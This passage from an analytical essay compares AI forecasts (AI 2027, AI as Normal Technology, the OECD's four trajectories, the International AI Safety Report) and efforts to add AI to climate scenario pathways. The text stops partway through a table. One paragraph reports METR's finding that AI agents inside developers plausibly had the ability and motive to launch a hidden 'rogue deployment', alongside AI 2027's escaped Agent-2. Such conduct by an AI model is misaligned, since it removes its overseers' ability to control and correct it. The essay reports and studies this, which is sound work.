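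In an invented example, a new model reads medical scans as well as a radiologist does. A company still has to turn it into a product that can handle blurred images, missing records and different hospitals' software. Regulators want evidence from real patients. Insurers have to decide who pays for mistakes, and hospitals have to reorganise so that somebody acts on the results. If a model twice as good came out the following month, hardly any of these steps would get shorter.

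Slow diffusion can also hold back capability, because many failures only appear when people use a system for real work, and developers need that feedback to fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not think that a company could reach AGI inside its laboratory by building ever larger language models. They think AI that improves its own design would still face the same external limits. In the long run, they expect AI to take over most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones, while people control the AI systems and decide how to use them. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.

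One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI could help people install it, while electricity could not. In a hospital, for example, an AI system could write the interfaces between databases, prepare the regulatory filing and train the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that regulators and patients would still want to see the system work over time, and that doing the paperwork faster would not shorten a two-year trial. This answer seems right for hospitals but much less so for a software company.

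The diffusion argument is weakest against the acceleration of AI research on which AI 2027 depends. OpenBrain doesn't need a regulator's approval to use Agent-2 in its own research, and its engineers are keen to adopt it. For this step, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other claim, that AI research itself needs experience from outside the laboratory. If that claim is false, an intelligence explosion could still happen even if diffusion remained slow everywhere else.

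### Eleven shared statements

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* began with a workshop in July 2025 at CSET, a research centre in Washington. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini drafted an article from his conversations with both sides, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented their views.

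Much of the article depends on its definition of "strong AGI" as AI systems that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper. The table lists the shared statements that have the clearest underlying disagreements.

| Both sides accept | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen add | Narayanan and Kapoor add |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, but strong AGI within the next decade would not be | It will more likely than not arrive within a decade | It will not come soon, or from laboratories alone |
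| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks show how close automated research is | High scores do not mean that AI can do the job; people will remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Soon afterwards it will matter more than any earlier technology | It will spread like earlier general-purpose technologies |
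| Nobody has solved alignment | Other safeguards will fail against superhuman AI | Other safeguards will help to manage AI's effects |
| A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | Automated research could well cause one | A lack of real-world data, among other limits, could prevent one |

The other five statements deal with policy or follow from the ones above. Four are that current AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions, that developers should be transparent and accept independent audits, that governments need their own technical experts, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. The fifth is the second half of the table's first row.

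Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since it is easy to accept that something "may" happen, and strong AGI would not be normal almost by definition. The first statement is more interesting because it fits AI 2027 badly. Both sides agree that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole "but not dramatically so", since other parts would hold it back. In the story, people still do some of the research in June 2027, yet the multiplier is already 10. Reconciling the two depends heavily on a footnote, which allows that AI might stop being normal somewhat *before* strong AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had also become more cautious by then, with median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033.

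The sharpest remaining disagreement is about whether AI research can speed up greatly inside a company. Rising benchmark scores cannot settle it, because both sides expect them. The article calls for measures that would distinguish the two futures, and its authors were working on some, but it does not name any. The two positions suggest some candidates. If AI 2027 is right, research should keep accelerating as AI takes over more of it, and models improved mainly inside the laboratory should also become reliable in unfamiliar workplaces. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that research speed would level off even as AI does more of the work, and that reliability would improve only field by field, after long use. Employment would be a later test, because the best models in AI 2027 stay secret for months.

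### The shared expectations in 2026

Benchmarks have become less useful about as quickly as both sides expected, partly because of problems with the testing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2 per cent in one mathematics test to 42 per cent in another. It also cites evidence that developers may adapt models to a popular leaderboard. These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of test scores but do not show that the underlying progress is slow.

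The joint article predicts that AI will not be able to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, a shared expectation that already looks too cautious. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster found by early March that his January estimate for time horizons was clearly too low. By the summer, after news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, he was also reconsidering his prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal, although he found that case more ambiguous than he had first thought. Mathematics is a special case because a proof can be checked without a laboratory or a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits are also weakest there, so fast progress in mathematics weakens their view less than equally fast progress in medicine would.

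The statement that nobody has solved alignment has held up well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that runs without human knowledge. In AI 2027, the safety team discovers in January 2027 that Agent-2 could survive on its own if it escaped, but does not know whether it would want to. METR's finding concerns a smaller act than escape and independent survival, but it covers motive as well as ability.

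Evidence on the central disagreement is still mixed. The timelines update mentions preliminary results in which the recent model Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research, on tasks with checkable answers. In AI 2027, this "research taste" is one of the last things people contribute, so the result favours an early take-off. Narayanan and Kapoor could repeat their objection that doing well on a test is not the same as doing the job. Estimates of the actual speed-up do not settle the disagreement either, because they range from METR's factor of 1.04 to 1.2 for coding to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

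### What the opponents could show

By Clarke and Martin's three variables, the race ending of *AI 2027* would count as a fast takeover led by one system, with an inner alignment failure. *AI as Normal Technology* would have no row in their table because it has no takeover. A wider table with a column for speed would place the two at opposite ends, but it would not show that both sides expected much the same from the next few years, or that both would call strong AGI abnormal if it arrived soon.

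Opponents who compare their views together can also correct misreadings, which a third party classifying their texts cannot do. Two groups of researchers had to guess how to classify Christiano's stories, and one of their counts depended on the guess. In the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor could explain that they regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, which is why they doubt that a laboratory can produce AGI on its own. A table entry reading "AGI: late" would have omitted this reasoning.

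Writing a joint article favors agreement, because people who write together look for wording that everyone can sign, and nobody had to put a probability on most of the statements. Only two camps took part, so the article cannot show whether anyone else shares their common ground. A table is better for finding combinations that no author has considered. For two accounts that already have authors, I would trust the joint article more on what the accounts mean, though a set of dated, numerical bets would have been better still.

 

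### AI 2027 in later work

The scenario's title has become shorthand for its plot. AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, ran a survey asking people to predict AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and AI Futures Project, describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated research leads to a surge in capabilities and then to many kinds of risk. The survey opened before AI 2027 came out, so its questions cannot have come from the scenario, and only the later analysis used the plot to explain what the survey measured.

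The survey's respondents, like the scenario, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They expected a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention this in their grading, which makes their own error look more understandable. But the survey and the scenario share a founder and reflect the same view of what matters, so the survey is weaker support for that reading than one designed by unconnected people would be.

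The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) compared its computing figures with those in AI 2027, and lists the project among the initiatives from which it gathered informal feedback while writing its scenarios. In both AI 2027 and CFG's Take-off scenario, automated research sets off rapid progress. Because the two projects were in contact, readers cannot treat this agreement as two fully independent judgements.

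## The OECD's four trajectories and their use in other reports

AI 2027 and its critics disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has built a set of scenarios around that question. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes what the best AI systems might be able to do by 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, includes a shorter version of the set. Many of the same people worked on or advised several of these projects, which affects how strongly their agreement counts as evidence.

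### Nine scores for each future

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and extrapolated trends, using information up to October 2025. They defined the end point of each scenario with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which are nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human-level ability. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (checking one's own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence.

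The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. In Progress Stalls, the scores are unchanged in 2030. In Progress Accelerates, every score reaches 5 except the last two, which reach 4 because robots still lag behind people.

Problem solving, the ability to combine different kinds of information through several steps of reasoning, rises by one level from each scenario to the next. In Progress Stalls, AI can do some university mathematics but struggles with unfamiliar or changing problems. In Progress Slows, it reasons like a researcher in mathematics and science if a person defines the task clearly. In Progress Continues, it outperforms professionals in many kinds of reasoning but remains weaker outside digital environments. In Progress Accelerates, it outperforms professionals in almost all kinds of reasoning and can revise its own goals when circumstances change.

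| Scenario | Problem solving in 2030 | Software tasks AI completes half the time | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2 | 4 hours | Training AI to reason may help little outside mathematics and coding | Some new algorithms are likely, and even weak returns from larger models would bring small gains |
| Progress Slows | 3 | 2 days | Each GPT generation has used about 100 times more computing power, which is getting very expensive | Analysts projected that five American companies would invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
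| Progress Continues | 4 | 24 days | Power, chips and data could probably support current growth until 2030 | AI may remain unable to keep learning after its release |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | Over 1 month | AI already finds better algorithms for developing AI | In one trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20% |

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four trajectories. That conclusion was reasonable in October 2025, but AI kept improving in 2026, so a stall would now have to begin later and at a higher level. They allow for this, giving the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau.

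Each scenario also has two variants, because abilities may not advance at the same rate. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, memory stays at 3, which limits problem solving to 3 and social interaction to 2 because both depend on remembering what happened earlier. In the Superintelligence variant of Progress Accelerates, most scores are above 5.

The OECD team assigns no probabilities because it considers the uncertainty too great. It reports that the experts expected levels that match Progress Slows and Progress Continues, although they found a much wider range plausible. This informal ranking is more useful than the hints in the UK government's report.

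### How far to trust the task lengths

The software figures rely on METR's time horizons, as the original AI 2027 timelines forecast did. Hobbs and colleagues start from tasks of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In Progress Stalls, task length doubles once more, then stops growing. In Progress Continues, it doubles every seven months until 2030. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10 per cent less time.

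If task length doubles every seven months, it doubles eight times in the 56 months from late 2025 to mid-2030, growing from 137 minutes to 35,072 minutes, or about 585 hours. The team gives this as 24 days, so it apparently counted days of 24 hours. But METR measures working time, and 585 hours is about 73 eight-hour working days, or more than three working months. The Progress Continues storyline describes tasks of roughly one month. Bengio and colleagues repeat the one-month figure without the calculation, so their readers cannot notice the mismatch.

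The scale also stops at one month, because the team doubts that task length is a useful measure beyond that. This limit makes the two fastest scenarios look closer than they are. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, about 15 doublings fit into the same 56 months, and tasks become over a hundred times longer than in Progress Continues.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary". By their estimate, Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30 per cent faster than the last, in 2034 if it were 3 per cent faster, and in 2037 without any acceleration. They used these extrapolations as one input among several, so a wrong figure does not invalidate a scenario, but the end points in the table are not measurements.

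### What the Safety Report kept and lost

Hobbs and colleagues published their paper on 3 February 2026, the same day the Safety Report came out (*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, PR Newswire, 2026). The OECD team thanks five people who worked on the Safety Report for their input, including its lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. The Safety Report's writers therefore helped to shape the four trajectories before they used them.

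Bengio and colleagues kept the names, main descriptions and technical explanations of the OECD's four scenarios. They also kept a historical comparison for each: passenger aircraft stopped getting faster at about 500 knots, the discovery of antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved at an increasing rate.

In their version of about two pages, Bengio and colleagues left out the indicator scores, the variants, the arguments for and against each scenario, the experts' expectations and the statement that the scenarios have no probabilities. They had to cut a lot at that length, and they refer readers to the full paper, but some of the cuts change how the scenarios come across.

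In the OECD version, public caution or government policy could stall or slow AI progress, and rapid adoption or supportive policy could speed it up. The Safety Report's shorter version explains each trajectory in terms of technology, resources and investment. An official who reads only that version could conclude that governments can prepare for the speed of AI progress but cannot influence it. The Safety Report avoids recommending policies, but it could have listed policy as a cause without recommending any. It does mention regulation and export controls elsewhere in the chapter.

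The missing statement about probabilities matters because the same chapter gives probabilities for a different claim. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among generalists with a strong forecasting record. Readers could easily mistake these figures for the odds of Progress Accelerates, which concerns the level that AI reaches by 2030.

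Bengio and colleagues also added labels, comparing AI systems to "expert collaborators" in Progress Continues and to "human-level remote workers" in Progress Accelerates. The second label is easy to remember but understates the systems' abilities, because in the OECD's storyline they also work much faster than people and outperform experts at almost every kind of reasoning.

The executive summary reduces the four scenarios to one sentence, in which progress could "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. This merges a future in which AI barely changes with one in which it becomes a useful assistant. The law firm Wiggin quotes the sentence, and Australia's Department of Industry paraphrases it in *International AI safety report 2026*. Another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, retells all four scenarios. The one-sentence version is accurate, but it does not describe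 what AI could do at either end of the range.

### Who advised whom

The lists of authors and advisers for these projects overlap. The Centre for Future Generations, which used a different method to produce its ten endings, consulted two OECD authors and two AI 2027 authors.

| Person | OECD paper | Centre for Future Generations | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamish Hobbs, Dexter Docherty | Authors | Consulted | |
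| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI 2027) | | Consulted | |
| Eli Lifland (AI 2027) | | Consulted | Informal reviewer |
| Tom Davidson, Anson Ho | | Consulted | Writing group |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | | Consulted | Informal reviewer |
| Yoshua Bengio | Interviewed | | Chair |
| Heintz, Jennings, Leavy, Ramchurn, Russell, Soto | Interviewed | | Senior advisers |

Seven of the nine experts the OECD team interviewed were the Safety Report's chair or senior advisers. When Bengio and colleagues call the OECD scenarios "expert- and evidence-informed", they are referring largely to the Safety Report's own experts, so the report's use of the scenarios adds little outside confirmation.

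The UK's AI Security Institute also has links to several projects. It supplied staff for the Safety Report's secretariat, and one of its researchers was the OECD team's eighth interviewee. It also helped to produce the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, in which progress likewise slows, continues or accelerates. The British team could have arrived at these categories without borrowing from the OECD, since anyone who sorts futures by speed of progress is likely to choose similar ones.

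Some of the exchange happened in the AI Scenarios Network, an informal study group founded by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. The Centre's team met there regularly with researchers from other civil society organisations, and they criticised each other's scenarios. The OECD, the Centre and the Safety Report also all use Epoch AI's figures on computing power, and the OECD and the Safety Report both extrapolate METR's time horizons. If those horizons are a poor guide to real work, both publications will be wrong in the same direction.

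### Why independence matters

Suppose a reader thinks a claim about AI is as likely to be true as false, and that a project is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true. One endorsement raises the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. A second endorsement from an independent project raises them to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If the second project only repeats the first one's endorsement, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

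Numerical estimates work in a similar way. If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, estimates from four projects are equivalent to 1.6 independent estimates, and estimates from a hundred projects are equivalent to slightly less than two.

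Nobody can work out *ρ* from a list of acknowledgements, because an adviser may have rewritten half a scenario or sent a few comments that were ignored. People with the same connections can also hold opposite views. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, both worked on the Safety Report, Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser, while Lifland reviewed it informally. If contributors who disagree this much accept the same range of futures, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among like-minded colleagues would be, though a range from stagnation to superhuman AI is easy to accept.

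The Centre's Plateau and the OECD's Progress Stalls both describe a stall in AI progress. Hobbs and Docherty had commented on the Centre's work before their own paper came out, so they could have taken the idea from there. But the idea is obvious, and either team could probably have thought of it alone. Contact between projects matters more for less obvious claims, such as how much automated research would speed up AI development.

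However, isolated teams make mistakes that a colleague would have caught, so a scenario that has held up to criticism from rival projects deserves more trust than one that nobody else has read. Reviewers persuaded the Centre that an arms race need not end in open conflict, and the OECD's expert group reviewed and refined the four trajectories.

But while this is a reason to trust each scenario more, it doesn't make their agreement count as several separate findings. Projects could get both benefits by writing down their main judgements before they talk to each other and publishing these with the final scenarios. Readers could then see which views the teams had reached separately and which had changed after discussion. Until projects do this, it is safer to treat the OECD paper and the Safety Report as one assessment of AI progress, and the Centre's scenarios as only partly independent of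 it.

### From capabilities to consequences

The OECD's page on *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* presents the four trajectories as a baseline for analysing the impacts of AI, but they contain little information about those impacts. A finance ministry cannot predict from a problem-solving score of 4 how many people will lose their jobs, because that also depends on what employers do with the technology. A defence ministry likewise cannot use the score to determine whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI that can complete long software projects.

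Users therefore have to add other factors. *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (World Economic Forum, 2026) adds workers' readiness for AI as a second factor, which gives four futures for employment in 2030. The same technical progress can then lead to different labour markets, as in two of the British scenarios.

The OECD paper covers politics and the environment mainly as influences on AI. Hobbs and colleagues mention that Google stopped building a data centre in Chile after concerns about its water use, and that data centres may account for 20 per cent of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies up to 2030. They treat both as possible limits on the supply of computing power and do not work out what each trajectory would mean for water or emissions.

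The OECD's trajectories are easy to reuse because they keep technical progress separate from its consequences. This separation becomes a problem when the consequences affect progress itself. For example, if job losses under Progress Accelerates led voters to demand limits on AI, a labour ministry using that trajectory would have to revise it.

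## Climate pathways and the attempts to add AI to them

The OECD published its trajectories only in February 2026, so few people have built on them yet. Climate researchers have shared one set of baseline scenarios, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), for more than ten years, and well over a thousand studies show how people use them. The five SSP storylines run to 2100 but hardly mention AI, and several groups have since tried to add it.

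### Five storylines and a matrix

A researcher who wants to estimate flood damage in 2080 needs to know how far the sea will have risen, how many people will live on the coast and how rich they will be. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) cover population and wealth. They are built on storylines that differ in how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions and to adapt to a changing climate.

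| Pathway | The world it describes | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Green growth, fastest in poorer countries | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Trends roughly follow their historical pattern | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | Nationalism, little trade, slow growth | Hard | Hard |
| SSP4, Inequality | A well-connected elite and a growing number of poor people | Easier | Hard |
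| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | Rapid growth that uses a lot of energy | Hard | Easier |

Demographers and economists turned parts of each storyline into numbers for individual countries: population, education, urbanisation and gross domestic product (GDP). They worked some of these out together, using education, for example, in the projections of both population and GDP. Integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use, then calculate emissions from these numbers. *Gridded emissions and land-use data for 2005–2100* describes how modellers next convert such results into maps for climate modellers and researchers on climate impacts. Each group can use the previous group's output without running that group's model. However, results pass in only one direction, so a drought calculated at the end does not lower the income assumed at the beginning.

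The designers left climate policy and climate damage out of the SSPs, much as the UK office left out new government action, so that each study can add its own and measure the difference. They also kept society separate from the climate. Another group of pathways, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), describes only the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The number in an RCP's name is the extra energy trapped in 2100, in watts per square metre, so RCP2.6 means modest warming and RCP8.5 extreme warming. Together, the two groups form a matrix with societies along one side and levels of warming along the other. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* calls this a toolkit for assembling scenarios, whereas the previous generation of scenarios came ready-made.

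*Water quality management could halve future water scarcity cost-effectively*, a study of the Pearl River in China, shows how the matrix works. It models 2050 under RCP2.6 with SSP2, RCP8.5 with SSP2, and RCP8.5 with SSP5. The first two runs differ only in climate and the last two only in society, so comparing them separates the two effects.

### What people took from the set

The Austrian research institute IIASA (2020) summarised the first detailed review of how researchers had used the framework. The reviewers found almost 1,400 studies in about five years. Roughly half were about the impacts of climate change and a third about avoiding it, and the rest extended the SSPs or improved the methods.

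Most of these studies reused only parts of the set. More than 890 used the population figures and more than 780 the GDP figures, but only about 580, or four in ten, drew on the storylines. Many researchers therefore used a number without the storyline behind it. This is harmless if they need only the number, but they may not notice when another of their assumptions contradicts that storyline. Other researchers kept the method and replaced the content. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of storylines in climate science, distinguishes articles that extend the SSP storylines from articles with their own storylines.

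In 715 studies, researchers combined an SSP with a level of warming. SSP2 accounted for 30 per cent of the uses, compared with the 20 per cent expected if all five SSPs had been equally popular. RCP8.5 accounted for 29 per cent, partly because climate modellers had results ready for only four of the RCPs.

Some popular combinations of SSP and RCP are doubtful. Several integrated assessment models could reach the warming of RCP8.5 only with SSP5, and could not reach RCP1.9 or RCP2.6 with SSP3. Together these findings count against six pairings, including RCP8.5 with SSP2, which the Pearl River team used and called possible. The reviewers were fairly lenient, since many such studies look only a few decades ahead or use a single number from the SSP. *Future socioeconomic conditions may have a larger impact than climate change*, a study of nutrient pollution in the Baltic Sea, even pairs RCP8.5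 with SSP1, which describes a sustainable world. Its defence is that RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 still differ little by mid-century, and that melting Arctic peatland could add its own emissions. This defence is fair for the 2050s but would not work for 2100.

SSP2 has also changed its meaning in use. *Deployment expectations of multi-gigatonne scale carbon removal could have adverse impacts*, a study of Asia, runs every scenario on SSP2 and describes it as a central "best-estimate" case. But the SSPs have no assigned probabilities, and being in the middle of the set does not make SSP2 the most likely. Describing it as a best estimate can lead to a scenario being treated as a forecast, even though no one has made one.

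### The missing technology

In a January 2024 commentary in *One Earth*, Henrik Carlsen, Somya Joshi, Fredrik Heintz and Björn Nykvist argue that climate researchers need to bring AI into the SSPs. *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?* (Rylander, 2024) summarises their reasons: AI already shapes how societies develop, it could affect every driver in the SSPs, and the SSPs cover most of a century. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), where three of the four work, adds that AI could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete. The 2020 reviewers had already listed unexpectedly rapid progress in AI among the futures that the SSPs might under-represent.

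One defence of the omission is that the SSPs describe broad outcomes such as income and population, and income in 2070 can be projected without specifying which inventions will produce it. Shocks also tend to look smaller over a century. The 2020 reviewers observed that even the break-up of the Soviet Union had only a passing effect on world economic growth. By this reasoning, fast AI progress would simply move the world towards SSP5, where technology already develops rapidly.

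AI could change how the drivers affect one another. In the SSPs, a better-educated population becomes richer. If AI did most of the work that educated people do now, a country's income could depend much more on who owned the data centres and less on schooling. A world with SSP5's income and SSP4's inequality might then be plausible, although neither storyline describes it. Carlsen and his colleagues therefore have the better argument, at least for the decades after 2040, though the omission probably matters little for a study of floods in 2035.

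According to Rylander, Carlsen sees three options for the future of scenario work. Researchers might give up on long-term scenarios of society because the uncertainty is too great. They might keep a database of influencing factors and recombine them for each question. Or they might have AI systems help write the scenarios. The second option resembles the morphological analysis that the British government and the Centre for Future Generations used.

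### Digital transformation in 62 countries

One way to repair the set is to keep the pathways unchanged and calculate what each implies for digital technology. Fan, Wilson and colleagues, including Carlsen and Joshi, did this in *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2025). They found only one mention of digitalisation in the original storylines, in a passage of SSP5 about global institutions.

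As their measure they took a United Nations index that combines telecommunications infrastructure, education and skills, and online public services. They collected data for 62 countries from 2003 to 2020 and fitted the equation

*Dᵢₜ* = *αᵢ* + *β₁*GDP*ᵢₜ* + *β₂*Pop*ᵢₜ* + *β₃*R&D*ᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*

where *D* is the digital score of country *i* in year *t*, GDP is income per head, Pop is population, and R&D is spending on research as a share of GDP. The constant *αᵢ* absorbs whatever is peculiar to a country and does not change, such as its culture. The equation explains about 78 per cent of the variation, and when the team tested it on data for 2022, the error was below 3 per cent. To project the score to 2050, they put in each pathway's figures for income and population and estimated research spending from GDP.

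An additional $10,000 of income per head raises the score by about 0.1. For comparison, Sweden's score rises from 0.94 in 2020 to 1.25 in 2050. The other two coefficients appear to be swapped in the published table, because as printed, research spending would have practically no effect. If so, 100 million more people raise a country's score by 0.08, as much as $8,000 of additional income per head. This would help explain why South Asia ranks sixth among twelve regions in the stagnating world of SSP3 but only tenth in the booming world of SSP5, a difference the team attributes mainly to the region's slower population growth in SSP5. A population effect this large is hard to believe, although more people do give digital services a larger market.

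SSP5 has the highest scores overall and SSP3 the lowest. By 2050, between 5 per cent (SSP5) and 45 per cent (SSP3) of the people in the 62 countries live in places with low or very low digital transformation. "Low" covers the bottom half of all the scores that countries reach between 2020 and 2050, so a country can improve every year and still count as low. In SSP2, sub-Saharan Africa doesn't pass North America's 2020 level until 2085, and that date may be too early because the region's two countries in the sample are richer than most of their neighbours.

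This projection has two weaknesses as a way of adding AI to the SSPs. First, the index measures connections, skills and government websites, so a company could automate its entire research staff without changing its country's score. Second, as Fan and colleagues admit, income and population determine digital transformation in the projection but are not affected by it. At a workshop the team drew on, 35 researchers and practitioners had traced influences in both directions, such as job losses and the growing power of technology companies in SSP4. The team described these influences in words but did not include them in the calculations. The projection is still useful for questions about unequal access to technology, for which the SSPs had no figures. It is of little use for studying advanced AI, and the team suggests that a breakthrough there might require a wholly new framework.

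### Electricity for data centres

The second repair concerns the electricity that data centres use. In *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues (2026) project this use to 2050, whereas most studies stop after five years. They identified three periods since 2010 with different trends in demand and efficiency, and combined these trends with projected levels of digital transformation. Their projections for 2050 range from 1,800 to 5,000 terawatt-hours a year across the five SSPs. In 2023, all of the world's data centres, networks and digital devices together used about 1,000 terawatt-hours.

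To be compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, the electricity that data centres use would have to emit less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour from 2030 onwards. At 100 grams, using 5,000 TWh a year would still produce 500 million tonnes annually.

Their most important result for anyone who reuses the SSPs is that uncertainty within the sector is greater than the differences between the five pathways. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Electricity use is the amount of computing multiplied by the electricity needed per unit. If computing grows by 20 per cent a year and each unit needs 15 per cent less electricity each year, total use rises by 2 per cent a year, or about 22 per cent in a decade. If efficiency improves by only 5 per cent a year, total use rises by 14 per cent a year and almost quadruples in a decade. Both cases could occur in the same society,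 with the same population and income.

A study that ran all five SSPs with a single assumption about efficiency would therefore appear to cover a wide range of futures but would miss most of the uncertainty. The SSPs' designers chose storylines that cover a range of answers to the two questions that mattered to them. Anyone who reuses the set for another question has to check whether the storylines also cover a range of answers to that question.

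### AI growth and two kinds of policy

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026), a preprint, goes further by giving AI its own framework. Its researchers asked experts how AI might raise or lower greenhouse gas emissions, and how large each effect could be by 2040. They then wrote illustrative scenarios based on three interacting factors (AI growth, climate policy and AI policy) and ran them through an integrated assessment model.

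The factors need to interact because each can change the effects of the others. Suppose AI companies double their demand for power. With strict climate policy, much of the new supply might come from wind, solar or nuclear plants, and with weak policy from gas. A rule that makes data centres bring their own clean power would change the result again and might also slow the growth of AI. A researcher who estimated the three effects separately and added them up would get the wrong answer.

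The results range from 11 per cent more cumulative carbon dioxide by 2040 to 1.4 per cent less, compared with a baseline in which AI has no impact. If baseline emissions over the period were 600 billion tonnes (a round figure for illustration), AI would add up to 66 billion tonnes or save up to about 8 billion. The largest increase is almost eight times the largest reduction, but the range has no probabilities attached, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely. It also rests on experts' estimates of effects for which data are scarce.

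Of the three repairs, this one comes closest to an integrated scenario, since policy and technology can limit each other. Its horizon of 2040 is short for climate research but sensible for AI, whose state in 2030 is already in dispute. The baseline assumes that AI has no effect on emissions, which is no longer true, so it will become harder to interpret over time.

### Inserting AI into scenarios of society

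All three repairs start from climate research. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) instead proposes a method for any field. Researchers write one set of scenarios about how AI develops and another about the context, which can be the whole world or a single organisation. They then "inject" the AI scenarios into the contexts.

Their argument for this comes from nuclear history. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States built its bomb during a world war and used it at the end. Virmajoki and Laakkonen ask what would have happened if the same science had been ready in the early 1930s, during the Great Depression, while Germany was rearming and Japan was seeking an empire in Asia. Governments might have used the weapons early, or the weapons might have deterred them from war. Nobody can know which,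 but the following decades would have been very different with the same technology. A scenario that describes only the technology therefore leaves out much of what determines its effects.

The example used to illustrate the method is the future of interdisciplinary research at universities. An invented version might have one context in which funders pay for joint projects and another in which departments compete for shrinking budgets. Both contexts have the same AI scenario, a system that can explain any field's literature to an outsider. In the first, chemists and historians use it to understand each other and start projects together. In the second, chemists use it instead of consulting historians, so the two fields cooperate less.

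The nuclear example suggests that an AI scenario would change once it was placed inside a climate pathway. Fear of a German bomb led the American government to fund the Manhattan Project, so the context changed the technology as well as its use. Virmajoki and Laakkonen accept that technology and its context influence each other. But if two sets of scenarios are complete before anyone combines them, it is easiest to leave both unchanged and describe how they interact.

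Adding the OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario to SSP3 would mean changing at least one of them. Progress Accelerates needs enormous numbers of chips, whose makers depend on suppliers in many countries, but in SSP3 countries trade little and technology spreads slowly. Slowing AI progress to fit these conditions would change the OECD scenario. If AI kept its pace instead, it would probably raise incomes far above the figures for SSP3.

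The climate matrix mostly avoids this problem because many different societies can produce about the same concentration of greenhouse gases, so researchers can keep societies and concentrations separate until late in their work. AI and the economy are much harder to separate. Insertion is a good start, and researchers who use it should then revise the AI storyline for each context.

### Checking whether developments support one another

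Cross-impact balance analysis makes this revision more systematic. It descends from cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in 1966 and first turned into a card game. In the older method, analysts estimate how the probability of each event changes if another one happens. In the balance version, they instead score how strongly one development supports or hinders another.

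This example has three factors with two states each. AI progress is fast or slow, the economy grows or stagnates, and the great powers are rivals or cooperate. The scores below are invented. Each shows how far the state on the left supports the state at the top of the column, and the opposite state gets the same score with the sign reversed.

| If this is the case | Fast AI progress | Growing economy | Rivalry |
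|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is fast | | +2 | +2 |
| AI progress is slow | | −2 | −2 |
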